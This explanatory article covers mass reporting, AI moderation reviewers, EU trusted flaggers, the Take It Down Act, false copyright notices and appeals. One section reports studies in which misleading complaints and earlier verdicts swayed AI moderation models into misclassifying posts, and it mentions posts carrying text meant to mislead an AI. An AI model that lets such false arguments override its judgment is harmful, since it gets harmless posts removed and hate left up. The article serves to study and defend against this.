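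Meta trained its new models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. If mass reporting led reviewers to remove harmless posts and nobody corrected the mistakes, the models may have been trained to repeat them. The 13% figure doesn't rule this out. If one in 1,000 reviewed posts were the target of an organised attack, getting every one of them wrong would raise a model's overall error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

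### Can AI ignore the number of flags?

An AI reviewer can help against mass reporting because it can process many flags without tiring and give the same answer every time it sees the same post. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 2% of harmless posts, and a platform starts a new review after each flag. A harmless post flagged 50 times then has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful decision. If an AI reviewer with the same error rate always repeats its first answer, the chance stays at 2%.

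Attackers could still succeed by flagging many different posts. In the earlier example of 200 flagged videos on a harmless channel, 13% fewer mistakes would only lower the chance of losing the channel from 57% to 46%. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which is less likely with AI. A model that misclassifies one video will probably misclassify similar ones, so it might remove nothing from most channels and dozens of videos from an unlucky one. An attacker who discovers a kind of harmless post that a model misclassifies could flag more posts like it.

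There seems to be no published test of mass reporting against an AI reviewer, but two laboratory studies suggest ways it could go wrong. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier verdicts in the same conversation can change how a model judges the next post. In the baseline test, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five ambiguous comments all ten times. After a run of mostly negative verdicts on other items, it accepted each of the same five comments all ten times. These were the five most extreme results for a small model, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, they are a good reason to have the AI judge each report in a new conversation, which is easy to do.

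The other study is closer to a false written report. For Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, the question was whether a dishonest reviewer could talk a model out of a correct verdict. The researchers had models label posts as hateful or harmless, then showed them a comment that argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of harmless posts in one of their two datasets that each model judged correctly:

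| Model | Before the comment | After a plain contradiction | After a longer false argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 67% | 23% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 11% | 2% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 71% | 56% | 15% |

The same kind of false argument was less effective at making these models classify hateful posts as not hateful. They still classified between 57% and 70% of the hateful posts correctly, down from between 73% and 94%. Another model, Llama 3.1, leaned the opposite way.

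A second misleading comment made the results worse, and a neutral request to reconsider did not restore the original verdicts. If a platform shows its AI reviewer complaints one after another, the number of complaints could therefore matter again, even if the model is never given a count. Asking the models to reason step by step and warning them about misleading feedback helped only partly.

The test was severe because the comments posed as feedback from a reviewer, which a model may trust more than a user's complaint. All four models are also older or much smaller than the best current ones, and the study didn't include Muse Spark, the model Meta recently told its staff to use for moderation. Still, even a plain contradiction, which anyone can write, had a large effect on two of the four models, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-8B.

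Hiding complaints from a platform's AI would stop false ones from persuading it, but the AI may then miss a code word or private threat that an honest complaint would have explained. It would be better to have the AI judge the post twice, with and without the complaint, and send the case to a person if the answers differ. With GPT-5.1, false arguments as persuasive as those in the study would send at least 32 of every 100 harmless posts to a person. An attacker could still take up reviewers' time, but could no longer get a post removed just by persuading the AI.

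The post itself can also contain text meant to mislead the AI, and hiding the complaint doesn't prevent that. Hiding it also doesn't help with impersonation and copyright claims, which neither an AI nor a human reviewer can settle from the post alone.

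## Trusted flaggers, penalties and appeals

Some decisions will be wrong whether people or AI make them. Rules can still determine whose reports a platform handles first, what happens to people who send false reports, and how users get a wrongful removal reversed.

### What European law requires

The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022), or DSA, covers trusted flaggers, penalties and appeals. Under Article 16, *Notice and action mechanisms*, hosting services must let anyone electronically report content they consider illegal. The form asks for an explanation, the content's exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender believes the notice is accurate. People who report child sexual abuse material don't have to give their names. The service must decide promptly and tell the sender the result. If it removes something,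 it must give the uploader its reasons.

Either side then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to rule. The platform usually pays the fees but doesn't have to follow the ruling. Small companies are exempt from most of these duties, though they must still accept notices.

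Article 22 of the DSA gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have approved as experts in a particular kind of illegal content. Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send plainly baseless ones.

### The people in the priority queue

To become a trusted flagger, an organisation must show that it is expert, accurate and independent of the platforms, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. It must also publish an annual report on its notices and what platforms did about them. The status applies throughout the European Union, but only within the organisation's field. The platform still decides whether to remove the content.

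The number of trusted flaggers roughly doubled from 46 in late October 2025 to 90, in 22 countries, on November 6, 2026. They include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations and private anti-piracy firms (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*).

For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) invited all 46 early trusted flaggers to take part and interviewed eight people from seven of them. Seven people from five of these organisations also joined a workshop to discuss the findings. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application, which took six or seven months. Trusted flagger status brought more work but no additional money, so staff fitted the work around their other duties, and at one organisation it fell to "whoever has time".

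After finding an illegal post, staff save evidence, write the report, split it to fit the platform's form, record when the platform confirms receipt, and keep checking until the post disappears. On Meta's platforms they can report only 20 web addresses at a time. Another platform allowed ten, through a link that expired after an hour.

Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that trusted flagger status makes platforms act faster and more often, but they base this on what the flaggers told them. Nobody compared the flaggers' notices with similar ones from ordinary users. The workshop participants also couldn't agree whether a platform's response time starts when they send a notice or when the platform acknowledges it. After seeing figures from the EU's public database of moderation decisions, one interviewee thought it held perhaps fewer than ten of their organisation's reports, although they had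 sent dozens.

The study is good evidence of what makes the work hard, but its sample is small and the researchers didn't interview platforms or regulators, so it is weak evidence of how much trusted flagger status achieves.

### Can a small expert channel keep up with AI?

If a scammer uses AI to make 1,000 versions of a fake investment advert and posts them on Facebook, a trusted flagger needs 50 reports to cover them all, because each report is limited to 20 addresses. At five minutes each, the reports take more than four hours, not counting the time needed to find and check the adverts. The scammer could produce another 1,000 versions in much less time.

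Some trusted flaggers already use AI to scan platforms and list suspicious posts. But people still have to review the results, and one organisation requires two people to assess each item. Better scanning therefore finds more material without speeding up review much. Demand for help is also high. The French trusted flagger e-Enfance (2026) handled 124,500 requests from the public through its national helpline in 2025, although these were not notices to platforms.

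Appointing more organisations will help, but their number would have to grow very quickly to keep up as AI-generated content gets cheaper. Platforms would do better to apply one expert notice to every near-duplicate of the reported item. The 1,000 adverts might then need only a few notices. This would not help with entirely new content. As with pooled flags, one mistake could also remove many harmless posts unless someone checked the looser matches.

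Removing the limits on web addresses would cost even less. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend a standard way to report across platforms, and the DSA already allows the Commission to support standards for it. Platforms may have legitimate reasons to restrict bulk reports from strangers, but those reasons are much weaker for 90 organisations that regulators have vetted.

Funding for trusted flaggers is harder to arrange. According to Euroconsumers (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines say that financial support from platforms is "not, in itself, incompatible" with a trusted flagger's independence. But an organisation that relies on such support has a reason not to annoy its funder, and Tech Policy Press' *More Questions Than Flags* warns of a conflict of interest. A common fund that all large platforms had to pay into would reduce this problem, because no single company could withdraw its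 support over unwelcome notices.

### Who should get priority?

Giving some reports priority makes others wait. If reviewers can check 1,000 reports a day and trusted flaggers send 300, 700 checks are left for everyone else. The priority is a good use of reviewers' time if trusted flaggers are right more often than other users. But it disadvantages people whose problem no trusted flagger covers, and Sekwenz and colleagues worry that groups without a well-resourced organisation behind them will be left out.

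Priority can also give a few organisations too much influence over what stays online. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) warns that platforms may check trusted flaggers' notices less thoroughly. The two groups, which campaign for free expression, are particularly concerned that if law enforcement agencies can send priority notices, platforms may treat these as orders, without the legal safeguards that apply to real orders.

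In October 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor social media and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals. The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May, say that authorities that can issue such orders should not also be trusted flaggers. Frontex would only request orders, so the proposal may comply with the guidelines' wording. But a platform that receives a notice from Frontex would know that an order could follow. A coalition of 28 rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. Jahangir notes that none of the existing trusted flaggers is an EU agency or a law enforcement body.

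Defenders of trusted flaggers can argue that priority channels existed long before the DSA, with less oversight. A study for the Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, which often chose members by reputation (Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Under the DSA, the names of trusted flaggers and their areas of expertise are public, and regulators can suspend or revoke a flagger's status if it sends too many inaccurate notices.

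This reply is convincing when the flagger is a hotline or consumer group, but not when it is a body that can threaten a platform with legal action. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI urges European Commission to strengthen safeguards against government misuse* (2026) calls for stronger rules to stop governments and police from using trusted flagger status to get content removed without the usual oversight. Requiring organisations to renew the status regularly would also help, since their expertise and independence can change. Ireland awards it for three years, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*.

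### Removal within 48 hours

The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA, but the Take It Down Act sets a deadline for removing intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic ones made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that the publication was not consensual.

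The case for removing the image quickly is strong, because more people can see and save it every hour it stays up. The act also helps people who cannot use copyright law to get an image removed. Someone can usually claim copyright in a picture she took of herself, but not in one that a former partner took or an AI model generated.

The 48-hour deadline may be too late for an image in a public post, because a post on X typically reaches 80% of its audience in about 15 hours. The duty to look for copies is also narrow, so the victim may have to send another request if someone alters the image or has a chatbot generate a new one.

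The main objection is that people could use the act to remove lawful material, such as a news photograph or a consenting performer's video. Unlike American copyright law, the act gives uploaders no formal way to contest a removal and sets no specific penalty for false requests. It also protects platforms from liability for removing lawful material in good faith.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Strict enforcement gives platforms a reason to accept even very doubtful requests. As an invented example, suppose a platform loses $10 in revenue and goodwill when it wrongly removes a post, and would certainly pay $50,000 for each valid request it refused. It would save money by removing anything with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being covered by the act. If it expected to pay for only one in 1,000 such refusals,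 this threshold would rise to about 17%.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because the act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, refuse or later find to be false. Platforms could reduce the harm by hiding the image at once, telling the uploader, and restoring it if a reviewer finds the request was false. This wouldn't disadvantage victims during the review, but a news outlet's photograph might be hidden during the hours when it mattered most.

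### Why the copyright penalty rarely works

Under section 512(f) of American copyright law, anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a takedown notice must pay for the damage it causes, including legal costs. This should deter the false notices that scammers use to get Instagram accounts suspended, but successful claims under the section are rare.

The word "knowingly" is a large part of the reason. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube take down a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, sued. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before they send a notice, but that a sincere belief is enough, even if it is wrong. The two sides settled in 2018, 11 years after the notice.

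The successful lawsuits mostly involved clearer abuse. The voting machine maker Diebold agreed to pay $125,000 after a court found in 2004 that it had knowingly misused copyright notices to suppress leaked emails. In 2015 a court awarded about $25,000 to the company behind WordPress.com and a student journalist, but the man who sent the notice never appeared in court. In 2019 YouTube obtained a $25,000 settlement from a man it had accused of using false copyright strikes to extort money from creators.

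A creator who loses a few hundred dollars of income has little reason to start a case that might take years, especially against a scammer who used a false name and asked for cryptocurrency. AI makes this worse because it makes convincing notices easier to send but does much less to reduce the cost of suing the sender. Platforms can act more easily because they can see all of a sender's notices and refuse to process more.

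### Stopping false flaggers without deterring honest ones

Article 23 of the DSA, *Measures and protection against misuse*, requires platforms to warn people who "frequently submit notices or complaints that are manifestly unfounded", then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider the number of baseless notices, their share of all the person's notices, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intentions.

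The number of wrong notices a flagger has sent and their share of the flagger's total both matter. Someone with 40 wrong notices may be an excellent flagger if they sent 400 in all, but probably isn't if they sent only those 40.

Suppose a platform suspends anyone whose last ten flags were all rejected. An honest flagger who is right half the time has about a 0.1% chance of this in any ten flags, while someone whose false flags are rejected 95% of the time has a 60% chance. Among a million such honest flaggers, the rule would still wrongly suspend about 1,000. An attacker could avoid suspension by spreading ten false flags over ten accounts.

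Article 23 has another gap. It covers notices of illegal content and complaints about decisions, but many false flags accuse people of breaking a platform's own rules, for instance on nudity or spam. Platforms can penalize these flags similarly, but the article doesn't require it. They must publish how many suspensions they impose for baseless notices. A low figure might mean either that few people send such notices or that attackers use many accounts.

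Suspension is a fairly mild penalty. Suspended flaggers can keep their accounts, and an honest person who is wrongly suspended only loses the ability to have notices processed for a while. Fines or account bans would deter more attackers, but they would also discourage people from reporting posts when they are unsure whether a rule has been broken. Many users already doubt that reporting achieves anything, so even a small risk to their account could stop them.

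In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 Americans to report posts using one of 54 versions of a flagging form. Participants considered the process more transparent if the form displayed the platform's rules, and felt they had more say if it included a text box. In written comments, they also wanted platforms to prevent people from abusing flags. The study measured how fair the forms seemed. It didn't measure how accurate the flags were or test whether the threat of a penalty would deter honest people from flagging.

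Showing flaggers the rules is still a sensible precaution, because it could prevent some honest mistakes without punishing anyone. Platforms could suspend only flaggers who ignore a warning or are clearly coordinating, and quietly give less weight to flags from people who are often wrong. A text box is more useful for making flaggers feel heard than for detecting liars, who can now have AI write a plausible explanation.

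### What appeals correct, and what they miss

The DSA also requires platforms to publish how many decisions they reverse after complaints. These figures are easy to misread. Meta's precision of about 91% on Facebook implies that about 90 of every 1,000 enforcement actions are wrong. Suppose all 1,000 are removals, half of the 90 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and reviewers restore 80% of the posts they appeal. Suppose also that 10% of the 910 users whose posts did break the rules appeal, and that reviewers wrongly restore 5% of the posts in those appeals.

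Owners would then file 136 appeals, and about 41 of them, or 30%, would succeed. That success rate is much higher than the 9% of removals that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a good case. Yet 54 of the 90 wrongly removed posts would stay down, mostly because their owners never appealed.

A low reversal rate can also hide mistakes. If a platform sends each appeal back to the same software, and the software always repeats its original decision, the rate will be zero and all 90 mistakes will remain.

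Users lose the most when a platform closes their entire account. In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on an account closure for the first time. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board's decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, upheld the ban but criticised how Meta handles account closures in general.

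More than 750 people had sent comments that met the Board's terms. Most said they didn't understand why Meta had closed their accounts, or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, and others said they couldn't appeal or download their content. Commenters described losing friends, customers and income. The comments don't measure how often Meta makes mistakes, because people with a grievance are more likely to comment and the Board did not check each story.

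The Board said users should be able to explain in writing why a decision was wrong, and that platforms should prioritize human review in borderline cases. It also said repeating the same automated process on the same information is not an effective appeal. Because the case was a pilot, these were principles for the whole industry, not formal recommendations that Meta had to answer.

The system had also failed the journalist. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew, and the Board pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Better appeals would not have helped her, so platforms need enough reviewers to handle urgent flags as well as appeals.

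Milder penalties would reduce the harm from mistakes while an appeal is pending. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts. Its main penalty short of a permanent ban is to block live broadcasting, which is only available to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period instead. That would stop someone from posting more threats, while anyone punished by mistake would keep their messages, photographs and followers.
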